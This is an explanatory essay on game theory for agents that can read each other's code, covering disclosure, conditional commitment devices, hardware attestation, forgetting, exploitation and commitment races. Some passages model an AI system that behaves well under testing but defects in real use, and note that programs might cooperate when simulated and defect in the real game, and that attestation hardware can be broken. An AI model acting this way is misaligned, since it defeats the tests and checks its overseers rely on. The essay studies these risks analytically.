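Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, proves a general result for games with private information, in which players can make conditional commitments but cannot prove what they know. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when it meets three conditions:

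- it is feasible, meaning that some joint plan of action produces it;
- it is interim individually rational, meaning that each player, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it;
- it is incentive compatible, meaning that no player gains by posing as one with different private information.

A split that gives a strong Country 2 more than a weak one is not incentive compatible, because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong.

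### Can an agent refuse to be read?

Country 2 could try to solve the problem by proving its strength, for instance by admitting inspectors. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that when proof is available, even players with something to hide may end up disclosing it. Suppose an agent's strength is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and the other side gives the agent an amount equal to the strength it expects on average. The agent can stay silent or prove its strength without effort or expense, but it cannot fake a proof.

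| Strengths that stay silent | Payment for silence | Strengths that would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3, 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

If everyone stayed silent, agents of strength 3 and 4 would do better by disclosing. Once they disclose, silence suggests a strength of 1 or 2, so an agent of strength 2 discloses as well. Only the weakest agent has nothing to gain from disclosing, and others can infer its strength from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

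The same reasoning applies to an agent that could show its code for free but refuses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a conditional cooperator gains by letting other agents read its code, so they have reason to take a refusal as a sign of a defector and to defect in response. DupocBot would defect without reasoning about motives, since it can't prove anything about code it doesn't have. An agent that refuses to be read therefore usually loses the other side's cooperation.

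Unravelling can stop early if disclosure takes resources. If proof takes resources worth 0.8 in the example above, agents of strength 3 and 4 may disclose while the others stay silent and get 1.5 each. An agent of strength 2 would have only 1.2 left if it disclosed. For code, these resources might include the work of making it legible.

Disclosure can also stop if the other side doubts that a silent agent was able to disclose. Suppose that half of the agents at each strength have no way to prove it. Some silent agents are then strong. If every agent of strength 3 or 4 that can disclose does so, the average strength of the silent agents is about 2.17, so an agent of strength 2 does better by staying silent.

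Doubt about how much an agent could have shown has a similar effect. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study an experimenter who publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs more and shows only some of the results. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many more experiments were possible, and selective disclosure would be tempting, the experimenter does worse than one who must run only the public experiment. An agent that publishes test runs instead of its code may face the same suspicion.

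Sometimes an agent doesn't want the other side to know its strength or value. A buyer who proves that a house is worth $20,000 to them may face a price of exactly $20,000. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games like this, in which the informed party would gain nothing if the other side knew everything. Under some further assumptions, the informed party can do as well in equilibrium as if it could commit in advance to what it will reveal. But in other equilibria it does worse than if it had no proof to show.

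In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, inspectors who measure Country 2's strength also see its weak point, which is in one of two places. Suppose that Country 1 gains 0.1 and Country 2 loses 0.2 if Country 1 attacks the right place, while Country 1 loses 0.2 if it attacks the wrong one. Without an inspection, Country 1 would have to guess and would lose 0.05 on average, so it doesn't attack. If inspectors found that Country 2 was strong, Country 1 would offer it 0.5 and then attack the weak point, leaving it with 0.3. A strong Country 2 gets 0.5 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

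*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, cites a condition that Hagenbach and colleagues found to guarantee full unravelling, meaning that all private information is revealed. The condition holds if arrows drawn from each kind of player to every kind it would like to pass for never form a loop. The weak point creates a loop, because a country that is vulnerable in the north would like to seem vulnerable in the south, and vice versa. When a country stays silent, there is then no single worst explanation for others to assume.

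### Disclosure with conditions

A strong Country 2 would gladly admit the inspectors if Country 1 were already bound to offer 0.6 and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton design a commitment device that can make this bargain. It contains two rules:

- The disclosure rule decides, for each other player, whether to reveal all of the owner's private information or none of it, depending on that player's device.
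- The action rule chooses an action using the other devices, whatever they have disclosed, and a random signal that all players share.

In the equilibrium, every player submits a device from an agreed set. If all the devices match the agreement, they disclose everything to each other and carry out the agreed plan. If one player's device differs, the other devices still share information among themselves, but they punish that player and tell it nothing, because it could use the information to respond better to the punishment. Peters and Szentes had earlier studied devices that disclose unconditionally. Those devices support fewer outcomes because they leave the punishing players exploitable.

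DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. The payoffs no longer have to meet Forges's third condition, incentive compatibility, because a player who pretends to be another type cannot produce the evidence. For example, a plan could give Country 2 a share of 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, with no war and no attack. Country 1 would then average 0.7, compared with 0.675 without disclosure, and a weak Country 2 would do no worse than before.

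| What players can do besides commit | Conditions that are enough to reach a payoff | War example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Feasible, individually rational, incentive compatible | No guarantee of peace |
| Disclose everything, unconditionally | Feasible, individually rational, and either incentive compatible or full unravelling | A strong Country 2 stays silent and fights |
| Disclose everything, on conditions | Feasible, individually rational | Peace is an equilibrium |

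The theorem assumes that disclosures cannot be false and that everyone trusts the shared random signal. Like the other folk theorems, it does not determine which outcome the players will choose. If Country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, unconditional disclosure would be enough to avoid the war.

Conditional disclosure can also prevent waste when players don't know how much others value something. In an auction that the 2022 version takes from Kovenock and colleagues, two firms bid for a good, and even the loser pays its bid. Each firm's value for the good is private and equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, although it could do so for free, and each bids half the square of its value. A firm with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32 and earns 0.32 on average. With conditional disclosure, both firms could reveal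 their values, and the one with the higher value could win with a tiny bid. The firm with a value of 0.8 would then earn almost 0.64 on average. This arrangement isn't incentive compatible, because the other firm would exaggerate its value if it didn't have to prove it.

### Programs that disclose on conditions

The devices in the theorem recognise only the agreed devices, just as CliqueBot recognises only its copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also build a more tolerant program by extending the ε-grounded FairBot. In a simplified form, it works like this:

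```
to decide whether to disclose:
    with probability ε: disclose
    otherwise: simulate the other programs, and disclose
        if they disclose and follow the plan

to decide how to act:
    simulate the others' decisions about disclosure
    if any of them withholds its information: punish
    otherwise, with probability ε: follow the plan
    otherwise: simulate the others' actions, follow the plan
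        if they all do, and punish if not
```

The full version also discloses to programs that are punishing someone else, so that the punishers can coordinate. The programs draw one random number for each level of simulation from a shared source, so that they all stop simulating at the same level. They can't detect which level they are on. Otherwise, a program could cooperate whenever it was being simulated and defect in the real game.

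These programs form only an approximate equilibrium, because a player who cheats sometimes meets a program that discloses or cooperates without checking its opponent. If the highest payoff in the game is *M*, a player who switches programs can gain at most *M*[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1]. This is about 2% of *M* for ε = 0.01 and 23% for ε = 0.1.

If a program's private information is stored in its code, the other side learns it on reading the code, before any disclosure rule takes effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules and showing only the strategy. They also imagine a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other completely. The copies can report to the original agents only what the devices decide, and if one tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They acknowledge that no current institution or AI system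 has the transparency and commitment their theory requires.

### The code shown and the code that runs

Everything so far assumes that the program an opponent reads is the one that acts. *Conditional Recall* describes hardware that can help establish this. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a secret key. The other side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read. This procedure, called remote attestation, takes much less computation than the cryptographic proofs described earlier. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, sealing off a language model slows it down by no more than 7%.

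Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware. Researchers have extracted secrets from sealed areas by timing memory accesses, watching which addresses a program uses, and exploiting instructions that the processor runs before it knows whether they are needed. Someone who obtained the signing key could attest that a program is running when it isn't.

Even a genuine signature covers only the program that was loaded. If that program accepts updates or fetches instructions from elsewhere, it may behave differently later. A careful reader would therefore reject code that can change itself. The reader would also require the sealed program to sign its final action, so that the owner couldn't substitute another program's choice.

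### Agents that forget

*Conditional Recall* uses the same hardware to let an agent commit to forgetting. It describes a hypothetical pill that erases chosen memories, though the person still knows they took it. Formally, someone who takes the pill can no longer distinguish some of the histories that could have led to the present, and the other players see them take it. People can't prove that they have forgotten something, and an ordinary program might have kept a copy. A program in a sealed area can show that its code deletes the information and that no copy can leave.

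The economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. The buyer's agent could solve this by inspecting the information in a sealed area and deleting it unless the two sides agree on a price. The seller could then safely show the information to the agent.

The same approach could work for military inspections. Each side's agent would examine the other's forces, negotiate a settlement and then forget what it saw. DiGiovanni and Clifton's device lets Country 1 learn the weak point but binds it not to attack. If its agent forgets instead, Country 1 remains free to attack but doesn't know where the weak point is. The settlement must not reveal the secret either. For example, an agent could signal the location by proposing a share of 0.601 if the weak point is in one place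 and 0.602 if it is in the other. *Conditional Recall* suggests that copies of a language model could check each other's reasoning for such leaks.

Forgetting can even benefit the agent that forgets. Suppose a shop sells to the same customer on two days, and the customer's value for the product is the same both days and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3 and then raises the price to 0.6 if the customer buys. Customers who expect this buy on the first day only if their value is at least 0.6. These 40% of customers pay 0.9 each over the two days, and another 30% pay 0.3 on the second day, so the shop averages 0.45 per customer. If the shop visibly forgets its customers, it charges 0.5 each day, half of them buy both times, and it averages 0.5.

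An agent can also use forgetting to put pressure on others. In another example, a carpet seller asks $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Each would eventually accept the other's price but hopes to seem too stubborn to give in. If the buyer takes a pill that keeps erasing any memory of how long they have been bargaining, the seller can no longer wear the buyer down by holding out. In one equilibrium, the seller sees this and accepts $4,000.

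## What does a readable agent lose to an exploiter?

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the hider if the choices match and loses 1 to the hider if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players can't both gain by cooperating, and a matcher that reads the hider's program will use what it learns only to win.

If the hider's program always chooses heads, a matcher that reads it chooses heads too, and the hider loses 1 every time. The same happens with any other deterministic rule whose result the matcher can work out. If the program instead tosses a fair coin that the matcher cannot see, the hider averages 0 whatever the matcher does. If the coin is biased, the hider loses in proportion to the bias. At 60% heads, for example, the hider loses 0.2 on average.

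The coin must also stay private. Many programs calculate their random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and a matcher that can read the seed can repeat the calculation. The hider then loses 1 every time, just as it would without a coin.

Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the readable player's payoff from action *a* against the opponent's action *b*, and let σ be a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Then

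max over *a* of min over *b* of *u*(*a*, *b*) ≤ max over σ of min over *b* of *u*(σ, *b*).

The left side is the best payoff the player can guarantee with a definite action, and the right side is the best average payoff it can guarantee with private randomness. The right side is never smaller, because a definite action is a mixed strategy that gives one action probability 1. In matching pennies, the left side is −1 and the right side is 0. Both sides are 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Chicken, so private randomness doesn't improve the guarantee in those games.

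The gap between a private player's payoff and a readable player's can be wider than in matching pennies. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a game in which one player picks a whole number and the other tries to guess it. The guesser wins 1 from the picker if the guess is correct and loses 1 to the picker if it is wrong. With ten numbers to choose from, a picker who chooses at random in private averages 0.8. If the guesser can read the choice, the picker loses 1. The paper proves that in games of pure conflict, a player never gains from being readable, no matter how much reading reduces the other player's payoff.

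### Announcing the odds

In matching pennies, the hider can announce that it will toss a fair coin and still average 0. It loses only if the matcher sees the result before choosing. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, study two-player games in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower then picks a best reply. They prove that the leader's lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as the lowest and highest the same player can get in equilibrium when both move at once. This also holds when the simultaneous game's equilibria include correlated ones, in which a shared random device gives each player a private recommendation that neither gains by ignoring.

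The result compares sets because a game can have several equilibria. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, an earlier version of the paper, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) add that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in games without coincidental ties. In those games, the leader gets at least as much as in its best simultaneous equilibrium.

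For ordinary equilibria, this is because the leader can announce the mixed strategy it would have used in its best simultaneous equilibrium. The follower's action in that equilibrium is still a best reply. If the follower has other best replies that are worse for the leader, the leader can steer it away from them by slightly adjusting its own probabilities, provided there are no coincidental ties.

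Most of these conclusions fail with three or more players. Suppose two friends care only about being together, and a third person wants to join them at one of two cafés. The third person gets 1 for finding at least one friend and −1 for finding neither. If all three choose at once, the third person averages at least 0.5 in every equilibrium. The average is 1 if the friends predictably go to one café and 0.5 if each friend tosses a coin. But if the third person announces the odds first, the friends can plan to meet wherever the third person is less likely to go. Neither friend gains by going elsewhere alone, so this is an equilibrium. The third person then does best by announcing a fair coin toss, for an average of 0.

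The leader must also be able to commit to an exact strategy. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can only promise to stay within certain sets of actions. If these sets divide the leader's options into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get by moving simultaneously and what it would get from full commitment. With other collections of sets, the leader can get less than the lowest payoff it could get by moving simultaneously.

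### Concessions written into the code

Outside pure conflict, an exploiter looks for concessions it can take without giving anything back. CooperateBot gets −1 against any program that defects, while the defector gets 3. A program that cooperates with every opponent whose source code contains the words "I will cooperate" is hardly safer, because DefectBot's author can add those words in a comment.

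Even a sensible tolerance for defection gives opponents a reason to defect as much as it allows. Suppose a program cooperates with any opponent that cooperates at least 95% of the time, to allow for occasional errors. An opponent that reads this rule will cooperate exactly 95% of the time. The opponent then averages 2.05 and the tolerant program 1.85, whereas both would have got 2 from full cooperation. Oesterheld tells Filan that game theory doesn't settle how severely a program should punish an opponent for defecting 5% more often.

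In a sale, the concession is the lowest price the seller will accept. Suppose a good is worth 40 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, and the buyer makes a single offer. A buyer who cannot read the seller's code, and who thinks the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, does best to offer 50. A buyer who can read the code offers exactly the limit.

| Seller's code | Seller's profit if the buyer cannot read it | Seller's profit if the buyer reads it |
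|---|---|---|
| Accepts any price above 40 | 10 | Almost 0 |
| Refuses any price below 70 | 0 (no sale) | 30 |

When the buyer reads the code, the seller with the honest limit loses almost its entire profit, while the seller with the limit of 70 gains, for the same reason as Schelling's house buyer. A higher limit would earn more against this buyer, but it risks losing the sale if the seller is unsure what the good is worth to the buyer. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be 80 or 100, a limit just under 80 earns almost 40 every time, while a limit just under 100 earns almost 60 half the time, or almost 30 on average.

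Language models can already write replies to an opponent's code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a model the source code of the opponent's program and have it write a program in response. The model then revises its program based on the payoffs it earned and tests of whether the program runs. They tested this on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where a good reply usually helps both sides. By contrast, a good reply to the seller who accepts anything above 40 would be an offer of 41, which keeps the price low at the seller's expense.

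### When the reader loses

A program that reads its opponent and always picks the best reply can be easy to exploit, because the opponent's author can predict how it will respond to any program. In Chicken, the best-responding program swerves against one that always goes straight, so it gets 1 while its opponent gets 3. Two programs that tossed coins without reading each other would average 1.5 each.

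Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which being able to read the other agent hurts the reader, even though reading is free and voluntary. The reader chooses the row of the payoff matrix.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When the row player doesn't read the column player's choice, the column player chooses left, which is better for it whatever the row player does. The row player replies with down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the column player expects the row player to read its choice before replying, it chooses right instead. The row player's best reply is then up, so the row player gets only 1 and the column player gets 2.

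The column player can do better still by announcing a mixed strategy. If it chooses left slightly less than a third of the time, up remains the row player's best reply. The column player then averages almost 2⅓ and the row player about ⅔.

In other games, whether the reader gains or loses depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each gets 2 if they go together to the event that person prefers, 1 if they go together to the other event, and 0 if they go separately. A reader who always follows the other gets 1, which is less than the 2 the reader might have got by insisting, but more than the ⅔ each would average in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

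These agents lose because they always choose the best reply, not because they read their opponent's code. FairBot also reads its opponent's code, but a program that always defects cannot exploit it.

### Paying to read the other side

In an ordinary program game, each player can read the other's source code for free. Kovařík and colleagues mainly study games in which only one player can read the other, and must pay to do so. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes her savings and the profit. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the system in a test environment and find out what it will do. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the system cannot tell the test from real use.

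| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Test, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice cannot test Bobble, she walks out, because Bobble would defect if she trusted it. Even if she can test it, she cannot trust it completely. If Bobble always cooperated, she would skip the $7,000 test and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then have reason to defect.

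In the equilibrium with testing, both players randomise. Bobble defects 7% of the time, so testing costs Alice exactly as much as the loss she can expect it to prevent. Alice tests five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and averages the same by defecting, since it gets $150,000 the one time in six that Alice does not test. Alice averages $16,250. Both do better than if she walked out, but there is still an equilibrium in which she does.

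If the test cost half as much, Alice would still test five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble would defect only 3.5% of the time, and Alice would average about $20,600. If the test cost more than $20,000, this equilibrium would disappear and Alice would walk out.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that testing helps in a broad class of trust games if it reduces the tester's payoff by a small enough amount. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the player being tested could visibly commit to a single action. Barring certain ties, such a test adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without the test.

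In other games, testing makes both players worse off. Suppose one player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The other player would keep the earnings in an account protected by a four-letter password. The proposer could try to steal the money, getting 200 for a correct guess and going to jail for a wrong one. With almost 457,000 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk, so the business goes ahead. But if the proposer can easily run a simulation that reveals the password, the other player expects the theft and turns down the proposal, so neither earns the 100.

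Kovařík and colleagues construct a game that is unfair to the reader if it never reads and unfair to the other player if it always does. Either player can opt out, so both profit only if the deduction from the reader's payoff for reading is neither zero nor too large. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that determining whether reading will make both players better off is computationally hard in general, so a simple rule that covers every game is unlikely.

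### The private coin and trust

All these results assume that the reader learns both the odds and the outcome of any random draw. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* and find that private randomness can destroy trust.

In their version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each get 20 if Alice trusts Bob's program and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Reading the program costs Alice 2 and reveals only the probability *p* that it will cooperate. Cooperation then unravels:

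1. After reading, Alice trusts the program if 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) is at least 0, which means *p* is at least 5/6. The 2 she has already spent doesn't affect this choice.
2. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a program that cooperates more than five times in six.
3. Trusting such a program earns Alice 0 on average, so she cannot recover the cost of reading.
4. She stops reading. Bob then does best to defect, and she walks out.

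Cooperation can return if Alice can also trust Bob partially and his program cannot detect whether her trust is full or partial. Suppose that under partial trust, each of them gains 10 if the program cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. Alice then prefers full trust only if the program cooperates at least 15 times in 17, or about 88% of the time. If Bob's program cooperates less often than that, she switches to partial trust, and he loses more from the switch than he gains from the extra defections.

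In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% program 92% of the time and a program that always defects the other 8%. Alice reads his program about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts him partially without reading. She averages about 3.4 and he about 17.2. Kovařík and colleagues prove similar results for a wider class of games with degrees of trust. But if the program sees Alice's move before acting, learning the program's odds never adds an equilibrium that is better for both.

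| Game | The reader learns only the odds | The reader also learns the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | The readable player averages 0 | The readable player loses 1 |
| Trust game without partial trust | Alice walks out | Cheap reading makes trust possible |
| Business with a password | The business goes ahead | The other player turns it down |

In the trust game, Alice's problem again comes from always picking the best reply. If she could commit to walking out on any program that might defect, Bob would have to submit one that always cooperates. In a program game, she can write that rule into her own program.

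Cooper and colleagues let programs punish each other for consulting private random numbers. When one of their programs simulates another that does this, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action, and the simulating program can then punish the other. Ideally, it would do so only if the private numbers affected the action, but by Rice's theorem no program can always determine whether they did. A program that looks at a private number and ignores it therefore risks the same punishment as one that uses it to defect.

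### Punishing a program for what it is

An opponent can also respond to parts of the code that have no effect on what a program does. Filan imagines someone who works out which decision theory an agent uses, punches the agent if it uses a particular one, and otherwise gives it $1 million. The agent's choices don't affect whether it gets punched.

In a program game, an opponent might cooperate with every FairBot except those whose text names a certain company. The company's FairBot works like the others, but it gets 0 while they get 2. Cooperating more readily would lower its payoff to −1, because the opponent would still defect. To get the opponent to cooperate, the company would have to remove its name from the code. CliqueBot also discriminates by text, defecting against every program whose text differs from its own.

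Programs that respond only to behaviour avoid this. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation-based programs respond identically to any two programs that behave identically. Such programs also give programmers better incentives, because a programmer whose program is punished can get better treatment only by changing what the program does.

However, behaviour is hard to define exactly. Filan compares CliqueBot with a program that defects if the opponent's text differs from its own and otherwise cooperates. Their rules sound equivalent, but the programs behave differently because each cooperates with its own copy and defects against the other. Whether two programs behave alike therefore depends on which opponents they face.

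Filan suggests comparing programs only by how they treat impartial opponents, meaning opponents that treat two programs alike if those programs act alike. This definition is circular unless it starts from some simple program that everyone accepts as impartial. Oesterheld replies that the paper with Cooper defines simulation-based programs recursively in this way, which partly addresses the problem.

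Oesterheld also thinks that depending on behaviour is not enough to make a test fair. For example, an opponent could punish a program for what it would do in a game that nobody will ever play. Programs that respond only to behaviour also cannot enforce some agreements, such as full cooperation among the three pirates when their programs share no random numbers.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to ignore the opponent's code and play the mixed strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. In matching pennies this means tossing a private coin, and the agent gives up nothing by doing so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it means always defecting, which gets 0 against FairBot instead of the 2 available from cooperation.

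DupocBot has the same guarantee there and can also get 2, but it gives up cooperation with opponents whose good behaviour it cannot prove. A firm minimum price protects a seller in a similar way, but the seller loses any sale to a buyer who values the good at less than that price.

An author can also make the code harder to read, but this helps only if reading is no longer worthwhile. In matching pennies with a readable draw, the matcher gains 1 by reading a fair coin toss. If the difficulty of reading subtracts less than 1 from that gain, the matcher still reads and the hider loses 1 every time. If it subtracts more than 1, the matcher stops reading and the hider averages 0. The same tactic backfires in the trust game, where Bobble averages $25,000 if testing costs up to $20,000 but nothing if it costs more, because Alice then walks out.

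When all programs are readable, other programs can also read how an exploiter treats its opponents. To exploit an opponent safely, a program needs to determine whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. Oesterheld tells Filan that this is hard to define in a program game, because the program takes only one action and the alternative never happens. In a repeated game, a player could defect once and see how the opponent responds. Oesterheld also suggests that an apparent CooperateBot may be part of a simulation that somebody is running to see how the program treats such opponents.

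Other programs could use such tests to protect CooperateBot by cooperating only with programs that cooperate with it. This would discourage exploiters, but it would also rule out cooperation with PrudentBot. A program with this rule would get 0 against PrudentBot, while FairBot gets 2.

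## Do readable agents race to commit?

In Chicken, a program that always picks the best reply swerves once it reads that its opponent will go straight. Each author would therefore like the other side to do the adapting. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this can push agents to bind themselves before they have thought enough about what they are binding themselves to. The argument has six steps:

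1. Some agents choose only by the expected consequences of their options and disregard how those options came about.
2. When such an agent learns of another's commitment, it yields if yielding leaves it better off than resisting.
3. An agent therefore gains if others learn of its commitment before they make their own.
4. It loses if it learns of theirs first, because it will then yield.
5. Thinking hard about a conflict includes working out what the other side will do. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought for long.
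6. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible demands, and neither can then back down.

Kokotajlo calls the agents in step 1 consequentialists, in a narrower sense than moral philosophers use, and describes them as both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation can stop them from giving in, just as a child may refuse to hand over lunch money today because doing so may invite more bullying tomorrow. Reputation matters less when the stakes of a single encounter are very high.

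### The order of learning

"Before" in this argument refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose Alice fixes her program on Monday, and Bob fixes his on Tuesday without having heard about hers. Alice gained nothing by going first, because Bob did not adapt to her program. Now suppose Bob predicts on Sunday what Alice will do on Monday, and immediately writes a program that swerves. Alice gains from her commitment even though Bob acted first.

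*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes four relations between two decisions: neither depends on the other, only the first depends on the second, only the second depends on the first, or each depends on the other. In a program game, the programs' decisions can depend on each other, while the decisions of the programs' authors are normally independent. But an author who can guess the other author's program is in the same position as Bob on Sunday. The race is therefore between the programs' authors, or between agents that can rewrite themselves, and it ends before the programs read each other.

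Readability makes the race more dangerous in one respect. An opponent can check whether a program would ever swerve, so its author can't bluff and has to actually remove the option. If both authors do this, neither program can avoid the crash. An opponent can also see and exploit a program's willingness to yield. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies conflict between AI systems, notes that transparency may make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible. Transparency also lets agents verify cooperative commitments.

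### Two collisions

Suppose each author in Chicken can submit a program that always goes straight or one that waits to see what the other does. A waiting program swerves against a program that always goes straight. Two waiting programs let a shared coin decide who swerves, so each averages 2. If the other author has submitted the hard program with probability *r*, the two choices earn on average:

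- always go straight: 3(1 − *r*);
- wait: *r* + 2(1 − *r*).

Going straight is better than waiting whenever *r* is below one half. If both authors estimate *r* at 0.4, each expects 1.8 from going straight and 1.6 from waiting, so both submit the hard program and get 0.

This pair is not a program equilibrium, since either author would have gained 1 by submitting a program that swerves. Each choice was best only given its author's beliefs, which were wrong. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies this situation using subjective equilibrium, in which each player does the best they can given their own beliefs, accurate or not.

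Agents can also come into conflict while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most each could hope for.

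Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a 12-slice pie and get nothing if they disagree. Alice values every slice at 1. Bob values each of his first 6 slices at 1 and has no use for more.

| Standard | Alice | Bob | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 | 6 | 6 × 6 = 36 is the largest possible product |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 8 | 4 | Each gets two thirds of their best outcome (12 for Alice, 6 for Bob) |

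Alice's program follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, so it demands 8 slices and destroys the pie if Bob demands more than 4. Bob's program follows Nash, so it demands 6 and destroys the pie if Alice demands more than 6. Each program demands too much by the other's standard, so both destroy the pie and the players get 0. If the players had swapped standards, Alice would have demanded 6 slices and Bob 4, with 2 left over.

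Reading the code does not settle which standard is right. If Alice could also use only 6 slices, both standards would give each player 6. Her ability to use the rest of the pie gets her more slices under Kalai-Smorodinsky but not under Nash, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should.

### Can a program wait and see?

An author can still race to choose which program to submit, even if that program contains a conditional commitment. The conditional commitment seems to remove the need to hurry because the author doesn't have to guess what the other side will do.

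DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. One possible program chooses its owner's favourite slot unless the other program is just an instruction to always choose the other person's favourite, in which case it chooses that slot too. If each person expects the other to submit this flexible program, both submit the fixed instruction for their own favourite, and they never meet. Accepting the other's favourite from the start would guarantee 1, so insisting on one's own is worth the risk whenever the chance that the other will give in is above one third.

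Agents could also make their demands revocable. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either learns of the other's demand. They could instead agree to drop the demand if it clashes with the other's. But an opponent who sees that an agent will back down has a reason to demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional demand.

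In the same way, the dispute over fairness can become a dispute over which standards to punish. Alice's program could read which standard Bob's program uses and punish it for using Nash's. If Bob learned of this in time, he would do best to adopt her standard. But his program could also contain a rule that punishes hers for using that standard.

### Making unfair demands unprofitable

One reply to Kokotajlo's post is that an agent facing an unfair demand has an option between giving in and going to war. It can accept just rarely enough that the other side would do better to ask for a fair share. Suppose two people are dividing $10. One demands $6, and the other thinks $5 is fair. If the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. A demand for $9 would be accepted slightly less than five times in nine, so it would also average less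 than $5, and making either demand earlier wouldn't change that.

This policy also reduces the damage when people disagree about fairness. If Alice demands 8 slices and Bob thinks she deserves 6, he can accept almost 75% of the time. Alice then averages almost 6 slices and Bob almost 3, whereas they got nothing when their programs punished each other outright.

The policy deters only opponents who learn of it before they commit and who care about the consequences. Against a program that already demands $9 whatever it reads, always accepting earns $1, while following the policy earns about 56 cents. An author who expects to meet many such programs may therefore decide to accept.

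An agent that follows the policy anyway is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Whether agents race then depends on which kinds of agents exist. The more opponents refuse to yield, the less an agent gains from a hard commitment. In the Chicken example, committing is no longer worthwhile once half of the opponents have committed to going straight. Kokotajlo accepts that wise agents might find better commitments, but worries that agents will bind themselves before they become wise.

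### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), rejects step 5 of the argument. It argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided it doesn't simulate the other side first. The agent should choose its commitment carefully, lock it in, and only then look at what the other side has done. The only other limit is that it must commit before it has done so much thinking that others can no longer simulate it and read its commitment.

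The post also suggests a way to limit the damage if the commitments clash. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other gets above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with a share *x*, then

*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 47. Demands that overlap by 2 points therefore destroy 6% of the pie. The extra punishment is there to discourage bluffing. Without it, a player could demand 70% at no risk, getting 70% from a timid opponent and 49% from anyone else.

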